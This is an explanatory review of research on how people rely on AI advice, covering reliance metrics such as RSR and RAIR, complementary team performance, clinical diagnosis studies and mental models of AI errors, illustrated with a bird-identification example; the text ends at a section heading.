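# Human learning, appropriate reliance on AI advice, and complementary team performance

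## AI advice, appropriate reliance and complementary performance

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Doctors work this way with software that reads medical images, lenders with software that estimates credit risk, and judges with software that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. The person makes the final decision partly for legal and ethical reasons, and partly in the hope of greater accuracy. People and AI systems often make different mistakes, so a person who caught the AI's errors and let the AI catch some of theirs would do better than the person or the AI alone.

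Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most human–AI pairs do not achieve complementary performance, and that on average they do worse than the better of their two members. One common explanation is that people misunderstand where the AI is strong and where it errs. Another is that people learn about the task, themselves and the AI while using it, and that this learning accounts for part of the pair's success or failure.

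To illustrate the definitions, suppose a volunteer for a wildlife survey sorts photographs of black birds into four species that beginners easily confuse: crow, ani, cowbird and grackle. For each photograph, an image classifier suggests a species, and the volunteer may accept or ignore the suggestion.

### Two ways of giving the advice

In the sequential procedure, the volunteer looks at the photograph and gives an answer, then sees the AI's suggestion and may keep or revise her answer. Decision scientists call this set-up the Judge-Advisor System (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023, *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*). In the concurrent procedure, she sees the photograph and the suggestion together and answers once.

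Suppose her final answer is "grackle", the AI also suggested "grackle", and the bird is a grackle. Under the concurrent procedure, nobody can tell whether she recognised the bird at once, thought it was a crow and changed her mind, or copied the suggestion without looking. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) insist on a first answer because without one, a researcher cannot distinguish a person who identified good advice from one who happened to agree with it.

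If the volunteer also sorts some photographs without advice, a researcher can estimate how often someone of her skill would have been right on a picture of a given difficulty, and from that how often she switches to the AI's answer. This gives only a tendency over many photographs, but to score reliance case by case, the researcher would need to know what happened on each one.

Most studies therefore use the sequential procedure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Twenty used a sequential procedure and four a concurrent one, with some using both. Outside the laboratory, many systems show their advice immediately to save time. The procedure can also alter the behaviour that researchers want to measure. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports that delaying or withholding advice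 can make people accept less wrong advice but miss more right advice. A reliance score from a sequential experiment may not carry over to a workplace where the advice appears from the start.

### What counts as success

Complementary team performance, or CTP, means that the person with the AI performs better than the person alone and better than the AI alone. Writing $P$ for performance, such as the share of correct answers:

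$$P_{\text{person with AI}} > \max(P_{\text{person}},\, P_{\text{AI}})$$

Outperforming the AI is the demanding part. If the volunteer alone labels 60% of photographs correctly, the AI 80%, and the two together 75%, the advice has raised her accuracy by fifteen percentage points, but the survey would get better labels from the AI alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that a rational developer would deploy a human-AI team only if the team adds something.

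If the AI is right on every photograph that the volunteer gets right, she can do no better than copy its answers, so the team cannot outperform the AI alone. Steyvers and Kumar distinguish this failure, where complementarity was never possible, from one where it was possible but the person relied on the AI badly.

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, case by case. Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so a person can rely on advice from a system they don't trust. For example, a volunteer may distrust an image classifier in general but still take its suggestion when she has no idea what a blurred photograph shows.

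Whether people can rely on an AI this selectively depends on the kind of errors it makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern a person could detect, from systematic ones. If the errors are purely random, the best policy is always to follow whichever party is more accurate on average. If they are systematic, for example because the classifier goes wrong mainly on birds in deep shade, a person who knows roughly when the AI fails can overrule it in those cases.

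The same paper also contains a competing definition, under which reliance is appropriate once the pair achieves CTP. This makes the claim that appropriate reliance produces CTP true by definition, so no experiment could count against it. The case-by-case definition separates behaviour from result, so one can ask how far the behaviour brings about the result.

### Scoring five photographs

Schemmer and colleagues score reliance with two ratios. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, and is the share of these in which the person ends up right. Relative AI-reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, and is again the share in which the person ends up right. Over $N$ cases:

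$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{CSR}_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{IA}_i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RAIR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{CAIR}_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{CA}_i}$$

$\mathrm{IA}_i$ (incorrect advice) equals 1 if the first answer on case $i$ was right and the AI's suggestion was wrong. $\mathrm{CSR}_i$ (correct self-reliance) equals 1 if $\mathrm{IA}_i = 1$ and the final answer is right. $\mathrm{CA}_i$ (correct advice) equals 1 if the first answer was wrong and the AI's suggestion was right. $\mathrm{CAIR}_i$ (correct AI reliance) equals 1 if $\mathrm{CA}_i = 1$ and the final answer is right. Each indicator is 0 otherwise.

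Here are five invented photographs.

| Photo | True species | First answer | AI's suggestion | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crow | crow | crow | crow | none: they agree |
| 2 | grackle | crow | grackle | grackle | RAIR, success |
| 3 | cowbird | grackle | cowbird | grackle | RAIR, failure |
| 4 | ani | ani | crow | ani | RSR, success |
| 5 | cowbird | cowbird | ani | ani | RSR, failure |

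Two photographs qualify for RAIR and two for RSR, and the volunteer ends up right on one of each, so both ratios are 1/2. Alone, she would have had three of the five right (photos 1, 4 and 5). The AI alone also has three right (photos 1, 2 and 3), as do her final answers (photos 1, 2 and 4), so there is no CTP. Had she kept her answer of "cowbird" on photo 5, her RSR would have been 1 and her final score four out of five, higher than her score alone or the AI's.

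Neither ratio is very informative without the other. A volunteer who ignores every suggestion has a perfect RSR and a RAIR of zero, while one who copies every suggestion has a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero. Both would score three out of five on these photographs.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out photo 1 because the volunteer's initial agreement with the AI doesn't show whether she relied on it or on herself. An older method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, includes the photo and scores only whether the final answer follows right advice and departs from wrong advice. By that measure, the volunteer accepted two of three correct suggestions, a rate of 2/3 compared with her RAIR of 1/2. The difference comes entirely from photo 1, which showed a crow she had already recognised. In Raees and Papangelis's review, ten studies took the traditional view, ten used RSR and RAIR,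 and two classified all eight combinations of right and wrong by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. These differences in scoring alone make it hard to compare results across studies.

RSR and RAIR also have limitations. RAIR is undefined for a person who was never wrong where the AI was right, because the denominator is zero. A skilled person makes few initial mistakes, so her RAIR may be based on only two or three photographs.

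Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They argue that scoring advice by whether it turned out right mixes two problems, wrong beliefs about how likely the AI is to be correct and poor decisions given what one has seen. Telling people the AI's accuracy may correct the wrong beliefs, while poor decisions may call for better incentives or a clearer display. Scoring by outcome can also count a sound choice as a failure. The table records a failure for photograph 5, but the volunteer did well to follow the AI if it is right nine times in ten on photographs like that one and she is right six times in ten.

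Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that the person takes the AI's answer when the two answers differ. The volunteer disagreed with the AI on four photographs and took its answer on two, so her level is 1/2. Suppose a second volunteer gives the same first answers but accepts the AI's suggestion on photos 2 and 3 and rejects it on 4 and 5. Her level is also 1/2, but she gets all five right. The first volunteer followed the AI often enough, but on the wrong photographs. Advice to trust the AI more or less would not have helped her. She needed to tell when the AI was right, which a person might learn to do.

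### Three things a person can learn

Learning about the AI means getting better at judging when it is right, and so how much weight its advice deserves. Suppose the survey gives outcome feedback, meaning that the volunteer sees the correct species after each decision. After a few dozen photographs, she notices that the classifier tends to mistake shaded cowbirds for anis. She can now be wary of "ani" on photo 5 even if she is no better at identifying birds herself. She has improved her mental model of the AI, which is her understanding of what it can do and where it errs.

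Learning from the AI means getting better at the task itself. The volunteer may learn from the suggestions, or from labelled photographs beside them, that this kind of grackle has a long, keel-shaped tail. Researchers can test for this learning by taking the AI away and checking whether she identifies new birds more accurately than before.

This kind of learning can lower her RAIR even as her skill improves. Suppose she learns to recognise the grackle in photo 2 at first sight. She and the AI now agree on it, so the photo no longer counts towards RAIR, which falls from 1/2 to zero because only the failure on photo 3 is left. Her final answers are the same, but her unaided score has risen to four out of five, so the pair now does worse than she would alone. RSR and RAIR describe how a person handles disagreements with the AI, and skill changes which disagreements arise.

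She can also learn about her own skill. Self-assessment is a person's estimate of how likely their own answer is to be right, and good reliance requires it as much as it requires knowledge of the AI. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) explain in *Who Should I Trust* that reliance on a given case should depend on whether the AI is more likely to be correct than the person. Advice from an AI that is only 55% likely to be right is still worth considering for someone whose own chance is 40%. People often misjudge their own chance. Steyvers and Kumar describe how someone who sees an AI err could rightly trust it less without noticing that they would have done even worse on the same problem. A volunteer who discovers that she confuses cowbirds with grackles, but almost never misses an ani, has reason to defer to the AI on photo 3 and keep her own answer on photo 4.

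These kinds of learning don't always occur together. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) concludes from a range of studies that competence, reliance, bias and people's ability to monitor their own performance can each respond differently to work with an AI. A volunteer could get better at identifying birds while becoming even more overconfident. Outcome feedback makes the kinds of learning harder to separate, because she can learn about the bird, the AI and herself from the same correct answer. Berger and colleagues note that feedback can help people assess both their own decisions and the AI's advice. If feedback improves a team, we therefore can't tell from the improvement alone which kind of learning was responsible.

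### Learning as a mediator

A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. For example, watering a plant makes it grow by raising the moisture in the soil, so soil moisture is the mediator. Watering also wets the leaves, but if wet leaves don't affect growth, they are only a by-product. Showing that a variable is a mediator requires showing both that the cause changes it and that this change contributes to the effect.

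Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, proposed that human learning is a mediator of this kind, and tested part of the idea with photographs of birds. By "learning" they mean learning the task. As a chain, the hypothesis runs:

AI design → learning → reliance → team performance

In the survey, the design change might be to show two labelled photographs beside each suggestion. The volunteer learns the shape of a grackle's tail from them and rejects a wrong suggestion she would once have accepted, so the survey's labels improve.

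They argue that experts correct an AI's errors better than lay people do, so someone who gains expertise while working with an AI should come to rely on it somewhat more like an expert, and RSR should rise. The reasoning for RAIR is less direct. New knowledge might help a person see why a correct suggestion is correct, or recognise the limits of their own expertise, so that they yield when they should. Schemmer and colleagues also allow that learning could backfire, because people may decide that they have learned enough and stop listening to advice they still need.

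Each link needs its own evidence. To study the link from design to learning, a researcher can randomly assign volunteers to see the labelled examples or not, then test everyone without the AI. The link from learning to reliance is harder to study because researchers cannot randomly assign how much people learn. The volunteers who learn most may be the most attentive, and attention alone could make them better judges of advice. Berger and colleagues, who see great promise in human learning, call for experiments that directly vary the opportunity to learn.

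A design can also change reliance without teaching anyone the task. The labelled photographs might make volunteers more likely to accept any suggestion, right or wrong, or they might show a volunteer where the AI tends to fail even though the volunteer still cannot tell a cowbird from a grackle. The effect of reliance on team performance depends mostly on how often each kind of case occurs. A high RSR adds a great deal if the AI is often wrong on photographs that the volunteer had right, but little if this rarely happens.

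## How case-by-case reliance adds up to team accuracy

Turning RSR and RAIR into a team score requires knowing how often each kind of disagreement with the AI occurs. Suppose the wildlife volunteer sorts 100 photographs, giving her own answer before she sees the AI's suggestion. The photographs fall into four groups, depending on whether her first answer is right and whether the AI's suggestion is right.

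| Group | First answer | AI's suggestion | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | right | right | 45 |
| b | right | wrong | 15 |
| c | wrong | right | 25 |
| d | wrong | wrong | 15 |

On her own she gets $a + b = 60$ right. The AI gets $a + c = 70$.

### The team's score

Assume that she keeps every right answer the AI agrees with, and that every photograph both of them get wrong stays wrong. Her final score then includes all of group a, none of group d, a share RSR of group b and a share RAIR of group c:

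$$T = a + b\cdot\mathrm{RSR} + c\cdot\mathrm{RAIR}$$

CTP requires $T$ to exceed both $a + c$ and $a + b$. Subtracting each from $T$ gives two conditions:

$$b\cdot\mathrm{RSR} > c\cdot(1-\mathrm{RAIR}) \quad \text{(to beat the AI)}$$

$$c\cdot\mathrm{RAIR} > b\cdot(1-\mathrm{RSR}) \quad \text{(to beat the person)}$$

To beat the AI, the volunteer must keep a right answer against a wrong suggestion more often than she keeps a wrong answer against a right one. To beat her own unaided score, she must switch from wrong to right on more photographs than she switches from right to wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi prove the same two conditions in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026). They add that when the AI is more accurate than the person, only the first condition matters, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

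With an RSR of 0.65 and a RAIR of 0.58, the volunteer's score is 45 + 9.75 + 14.5, or about 69, which is nine points better than she does alone but just short of the AI. She avoids 9.75 of the AI's errors but rejects 10.5 of its right answers. If RSR rises to 0.75 and RAIR to 0.66, the score is 45 + 11.25 + 16.5, or about 73, and the pair achieves CTP. Perfect reliance would give a score of 85, because neither she nor the AI is right in group d.

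The assumption about group d is safest when there are only two possible answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that with more than two, a team may settle on an answer that neither party proposed. If the volunteer thinks "crow" and the AI suggests "ani", the disagreement may make her look again and see a grackle. She may also abandon a right answer that the AI shares. The exact score therefore adds any photographs she gets right in group d and subtracts any she gets wrong in group a.

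Pooling people's scores in the formula also hides differences between them. Suppose one volunteer scores 80 alone and ignores the AI, while another scores 50 alone and copies it. If the AI scores 70, the volunteers' average rises from 65 to 75. This looks like CTP because 75 is also above the AI's score, but neither volunteer did better than the higher of their own solo score and the AI's. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) draws this distinction between population and individual complementarity.

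### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues published counts for seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final diagnosis. The table shows the quantities in the formula, calculated from those counts. Groups b and c and the three accuracies are given as percentages of all diagnoses.

| Study | b | c | RSR | RAIR | Clinicians | AI | Together |
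|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 14 | 18 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 10 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 59 | 70 | 66 |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 9 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 73 | 83 | 78 |
| Bowel lesions, endoscopy | 9 | 12 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 78 | 81 | 80 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 15 | 12 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 83 | 80 | 84 |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 14 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 77 | 73 | 80 |
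| Spinal X-rays | 17 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 79 | 78 | 88 |

Only the last three achieved CTP. Clinicians relied on the AI slightly better for bowel lesions than for ulcerative colitis by both measures (before rounding, RAIR was 0.345 against 0.335), but only the colitis team was more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. The colitis clinicians had more right answers of their own to keep when the AI was wrong. In the bowel study, clinicians avoided 336 of the AI's errors but rejected 350 of its right answers, so the team got 14 fewer of the 4,480 diagnoses right than the AI alone.

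In all four failures the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Even with its advice, they did worse than the AI, mainly because they kept their own wrong answers. In each study they kept at least 85% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but accepted at most 41% of the AI's corrections when they were wrong. Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts fit that explanation less well.

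The colitis study also shows how much the simplifying assumptions can matter. The final diagnoses included 70 more right answers than the clinicians' first ones. A net 37 of those 70 came from cases where the clinician and the AI were both right or both wrong at first, all of which RSR and RAIR leave out.

### How learning moves the cases

So far the four groups have stayed fixed. But a volunteer who learns the task changes her first answers, which moves photographs from one group to another. The three examples below show how the groups could change while the AI's answers, RSR (0.65) and RAIR (0.58) stay the same.

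| What she learns | a | b | c | d | Alone | Together | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60 | 69 | 85 |
| Some birds the AI knows and some it misses | 55 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 75 | 77 | 90 |
| Only birds the AI knows | 60 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 75 | 76 | 85 |
| Birds the AI knows, and some of its mistakes | 60 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 65 | 69 | 75 |

In the second row, the pair goes from failing to achieve CTP to achieving it, although the volunteer handles disagreements exactly as before. Learning can therefore improve a team's performance without changing reliance, which complicates the chain from learning to reliance to performance.

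In the bottom row, she has become more skilled, but the team is no more accurate. She now makes ten mistakes she used to avoid. The AI makes the same ones, so she sees no disagreement that might prompt her to reconsider. Even if she kept every remaining correct answer when the AI disagreed, she would need a RAIR above 0.5 to beat the AI. This could plausibly happen to a volunteer who learns mostly from the AI's suggestions.

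*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that complementarity is possible only while the AI is strong enough to help but not so strong that the person is redundant, and that this range narrows as the AI's information overlaps more with the person's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how much human and model errors can overlap, and finds that current models don't naturally meet them on real forecasting questions. Prompts meant to make the models' errors differ from people's had little effect.

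Learning also changes the two ratios themselves, as it did when the volunteer learned to recognise the grackle in photo 2. Suppose that 15 of the 25 photographs in group c are clear and 10 are blurred. The volunteer accepts the AI's correction on 80% of the clear ones and 25% of the blurred ones, which gives her RAIR of 0.58. She then learns to name all the clear ones, so they move to group a and only the blurred ones remain in group c. Her RAIR drops to 0.25, although she treats each blurred photograph as she did before. RSR can drop in a similar way. If the AI misidentifies a bird that she has only just learned, the photograph enters group b, and she may easily give up her correct answer because she is still unsure of it.

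This is a selection problem. If an experimenter shows labelled examples to half the volunteers and they learn from them, RAIR for the two halves is calculated from different photographs. Matching the photographs doesn't fully solve the problem, because the taught volunteers who still get a given bird wrong are likely to be the slower learners. It is safer to sort the cases by the answers everyone gave before the teaching began. At the least, a study should report the sizes of all four groups alongside the ratios.

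Whether a gain in one ratio offsets a loss in the other also depends on the group sizes. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had a higher RAIR than those who saw feature-based explanations, and a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. By the formula, a gain in RAIR outweighs a loss in RSR when $c$ times the gain exceeds $b$ times the loss. For the volunteer at the start, with 25 photographs in group c and 15 in group b, a gain of 0.10 in RAIR would offset a loss of up to about 0.17 in RSR. For the colorectal endoscopists, whose group b was larger than their group c, the same gain would offset a loss of only about 0.07.

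### Following more advice without telling good from bad

A team's accuracy can also rise when nobody has learned anything. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show this for decisions with two possible answers, where the person sees the AI's advice from the start. Let $q$ be the AI's accuracy and $A$ the share of its advice that the person follows. If she follows right and wrong advice equally often, her expected accuracy is

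$$A\,q + (1-A)(1-q)$$

With an AI that is right 70% of the time, someone who blindly follows half its advice scores 50%, and someone who blindly follows 90% of it scores 66%. Every ten-point increase in adherence adds four points of accuracy. Accuracy peaks at 70%, when the person follows all the advice, so blind adherence can't be expected to produce complementary team performance.

A team cannot outperform the AI if the person follows too little of its advice. To beat an AI with accuracy $q$, the person must follow more than a fraction $2q - 1$ of its advice, which is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. For example, an AI that is right on 70 of 100 cases makes 30 errors, so someone who overrides it 60 times corrects at most 30 errors and spoils at least 30 right answers, breaking even at best.

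In small samples, a team can achieve CTP by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who blindly follows seven of ten recommendations from an AI with 70% accuracy will beat it about 18% of the time. Even over 100 decisions, a person who blindly follows 95% of the recommendations from an AI with 60% accuracy has about a 31% chance of beating it.

RSR and RAIR can distinguish better discernment from a greater willingness to follow advice. When a person and the AI disagree and there are two possible answers, RAIR is the rate at which she follows right advice, and one minus RSR is the rate at which she follows wrong advice. If the rates are equal, she isn't telling good advice from bad. In the worked example with a score of 69, the rates are 58% for right advice and 35% for wrong advice. In the one with a score of 73, they are 66% and 25%, so the improvement reflects better discernment.

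Schemmer and colleagues asked about 200 people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the reviews the researchers had selected. Without explanations, RSR was 72% and RAIR was 30%, so people gave in to wrong advice 28% of the time and to right advice 30% of the time. These nearly equal rates show that people were stubborn and had almost no discernment, although the researchers read the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its judgement, the rates were 31% and 39%, a modest sign of discernment. Neither group achieved CTP.

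*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of higher accuracy that came only from adherence to AI advice. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI assessed each car from its photographs and its specifications, and the researchers chose the listings so that its combined advice was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the combined advice, and some people also saw the separate assessments from the photographs and the specifications, written explanations, or both.

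| What people saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations too | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

With the fuller display, accuracy rose by 5.1 points and overall adherence to the AI's advice rose from 64.9% to 74.1%. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, when the AI is 75% accurate, an increase in adherence of that size adds 4.6 points if people agree with the AI more often regardless of whether it is right. Nearly all of the improvement is therefore what one would expect if people had just agreed with the AI more often. They still scored well below the 75% they would have reached by always following its advice.

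Showing participants the separate verdicts affected their decisions when the verdicts agreed, but changed almost nothing when they conflicted. When the verdicts agreed, showing them led participants to follow right advice more often, up from about 71% to 80%, but to override wrong advice less often, down from 37.5% to 25%. Agreement didn't indicate whether the advice was right, because the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether the verdicts agreed or not. Participants couldn't discover this because they never learned the correct answers. Each person also saw only four cars on which the AI was wrong, so the experiment could have missed a small change in how well people caught errors.

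Mishra and colleagues count reliance as "appropriate" when the final decision is correct. This is equivalent to the case-by-case definition when there are two possible answers and no first answer is recorded. Their measure rose even though people got no better at telling right advice from wrong. Finding out whether people have learned when to trust an AI requires measuring separately how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

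### What a person could have known

Guo and colleagues object that scoring advice by its outcome confuses wrong beliefs with poor decisions. They also describe a contradiction in the literature. When a team does better than the person but worse than the AI, the natural diagnosis is that people followed the AI too little. Yet when researchers apply the usual definition of appropriate reliance, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people followed the AI too much.

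Their remedy is to compare people with a hypothetical rational decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's answer and the AI's. This decision-maker knows the odds that each answer is right, but not which one is, and picks the one with the better odds. Suppose that 15 of the volunteer's 40 disagreements with the AI involve birds in shade, where she is right on 10 and the AI on 5. The other 25 involve birds in good light, where she is right on 5 and the AI on 20. The rational decision-maker would choose her answer in shade and the AI's in good light. That gets 30 of the 40 right, for a total score of 75, an RSR of 0.67 and a RAIR of 0.80. Nobody with only this information could expect to do better, so it makes little sense to treat the ten remaining errors as faults.

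Guo and colleagues then split the shortfall into two losses. The volunteer who scored 69 follows the AI on about 20 of the 40 disagreements, while the rational decision-maker follows it on 25. A rational decision-maker limited to 20 would follow it only on birds in good light and score 72. The three points between 75 and 72 are the volunteer's reliance loss, which comes from following the AI at the wrong rate. The three points between 72 and 69 are her discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong photographs. To compare studies, they divide each loss by the most that a rational combination could add to the better party's score alone, here 75 minus 70.

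They applied this to three earlier experiments. In a 2019 study of fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would gain very little from their answers, so the experiment could hardly have produced CTP. In the law-school admission questions that Bansal and colleagues used, people followed the AI too often, as the original paper had suspected, but nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not have fixed the problem. In a study of re-arrest predictions by Fogliato and colleagues, people who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than people who saw it immediately.

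The method is hard to apply when every case is a unique text or picture. To know what a rational person would do, a researcher must estimate the odds for each kind of case, and there are no repeated cases to average over. For their main results, Guo and colleagues assumed the decision-maker knew the observed answers in advance. The benchmark then equals $a + b + c$, the score for perfect RSR and RAIR, and the method largely loses its advantage over judging by hindsight. Guo and colleagues also checked their conclusions with a second estimate, which groups similar cases and errs in the other direction.

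RSR and RAIR can't show whether a mistake was avoidable. They do show, without any model of what the person knew, which disagreements cost the team its accuracy, and with the group sizes they determine whether it achieved CTP. The same numbers also yield Guo and colleagues' reliance level:

$$\frac{b\,(1-\mathrm{RSR}) + c\cdot\mathrm{RAIR}}{b + c}$$

This assumes that a person who gives up a correct answer switches to the AI's. A researcher who has recorded participants' first answers can therefore report both kinds of measure from one experiment. Raees and Papangelis find little research so far on whether the competing measures are valid across domains.

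Neither approach explains why the volunteer followed the AI on the wrong photographs. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination loss can come from misjudging either the AI's chance of being right or one's own. One volunteer may not know that the classifier does poorly in shade, while another may not know that she herself does well there. Both can lose the same points, but they need to learn different things.

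## What a mental model of the AI explains and what it leaves out

A volunteer who follows the AI on the wrong photographs may simply not know where it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a testable account of team performance on this idea. The AI's error boundary is the line between the kinds of case it gets right and the kinds it gets wrong. They treat the person's mental model as a map of that line:

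$$m: x' \rightarrow \{\text{trust},\ \text{do not trust}\}$$

Here $x'$ is the set of features of a case that the person can see, which may differ from those the AI uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips his medication, while the hospital's software lacks this information. If her map matches the error boundary, she relies on the AI appropriately in every case. On this account, two AI systems with the same accuracy can produce teams of different quality, because one system's errors are easier to learn.

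### Learning where the AI fails

Bansal and colleagues expected people to learn an error boundary more easily if it was simple and consistent. A classifier that fails on birds in shade has a simpler boundary than one that fails on adult birds in shade and young birds in flight. The first boundary is also consistent if that classifier fails on every bird in shade and on no others.

They tested this with a game set on an assembly line. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours went past, and an AI called Marvin suggested whether each was defective. Players could accept the suggestion or press a "compute" button that always gave the right answer. Accepting a right suggestion earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The game chose at random which objects were defective, so players couldn't learn to spot defects themselves and could learn only when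 to trust Marvin.

Players learned when to override Marvin, the AI. In one version of the game, Marvin failed on small circles. One player first learned to override it on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour didn't matter. Players earned less when two rules described Marvin's errors instead of one, and when the objects had more visible features. When Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, the share of players making the best choice still rose over time. But when it also failed on 15% of the objects outside the rule, that share stayed close to half.

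The payoffs may partly explain the last result. If Marvin is right with probability $p$, accepting its suggestion earns $4p - 16(1-p) = 20p - 16$ cents on average. Outside the rule, that is 4 cents if Marvin never errs there but only 1 cent if it errs 15% of the time, so players had less reason to learn the boundary, which was also harder to learn. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, which probably removed some who had tried and failed to learn.

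*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) provides stronger evidence, using the same game to study software updates. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the new version made errors on objects where players had been able to trust Marvin, teams scored lower than teams that kept the old version. The task was the same and Marvin was more accurate overall, so the natural explanation is that players were still relying on their mental model of the old version.

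The US defence research agency DARPA funded a more lifelike test in its Explainable AI (XAI) programme. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, paired people with deliberately flawed AI helpers in a small battle game built in StarCraft II. One helper stopped attacking and just walked towards the enemy whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players could choose when to use the helper, which did badly in about a third of the attacks.

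Many players formed wrong beliefs about the helpers and held on to those beliefs. Some described a helper as scared of big enemies. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way. After a guided tutorial that explained the helper's actions, players had more accurate mental models, chose better when to use the helper and scored higher. Some lured enemies out of the bottom left so that the helper would keep working. Players always played without explanations first, so practice may have contributed, although they showed no significant improvement without explanations.

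These experiments give good reason to think that knowing where an AI fails can improve a team's performance. They do not show whether that knowledge is enough when people must also produce their own answers.

### Reliable compared with whom?

Bansal and colleagues' map has no place for the person's own ability. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that an AI is right 75% of the time. Someone who is right 50% of the time should follow its advice, while someone who is right 90% of the time should override it. If the AI is right with probability $p$, the person with probability $h$, and their errors are independent, then the chance that the AI is the one who is right when they disagree is

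$$\frac{p(1-h)}{p(1-h) + h(1-p)}$$

This comes to 75% for the first person and 25% for the second. Even if both have the same perfectly accurate beliefs about the AI, they should do opposite things.

This difference did not show up in the assembly-line game because the compute button gave every player a perfect answer at the same price. For every player, accepting Marvin's suggestion paid off when it was more than 80% likely to be right. Without the button, players would have had to answer for themselves, and accepting would have paid off whenever Marvin was more likely to be right than they were.

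Ma and colleagues estimated how likely the person and the AI were each to be right in a given case, then tested three ways of using those estimates to guide the person. In their experiment with 293 people, these methods led to more appropriate trust in the AI than showing its confidence alone.

People's confidence in their own answers seems to affect whether they take advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examines 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants. The more confident participants were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58). This held after the researchers accounted for whether the participant and the AI were right, so accuracy alone doesn't explain it. The sample was small, and the researchers chose this analysis after the experiment.

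In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) directly measured how people rate an AI and themselves. They gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either an AI or another person. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the real scores.

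The researchers analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats a score $x$ as a noisy function of ability $a$ minus difficulty $d$:

$$x = f(a - d)$$

Examiners normally use actual scores to infer ability and difficulty. Kelly and colleagues also applied the equation to participants' estimates of their own and their partner's scores. From these, they inferred how able each participant believed each party to be, and examined whether people credited an AI with one general ability or with different abilities in different topics.

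Participants distinguished between topics, but they expected an AI's abilities across topics to be much more strongly correlated than another person's, even though the real abilities of the AI and human partners had similar patterns. Before seeing any scores, they expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they would themselves, compared with 0.8 more for another person. Feedback changed their view of the partner faster than their view of themselves. By the end, participants with a weak partner rated that partner about equal to themselves, although these partners scored about three points below the average participant. Someone with those beliefs would defer too often, but participants never received advice, so the experiment measured their mental models and not their reliance on the AI.

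### A tutorial in self-assessment

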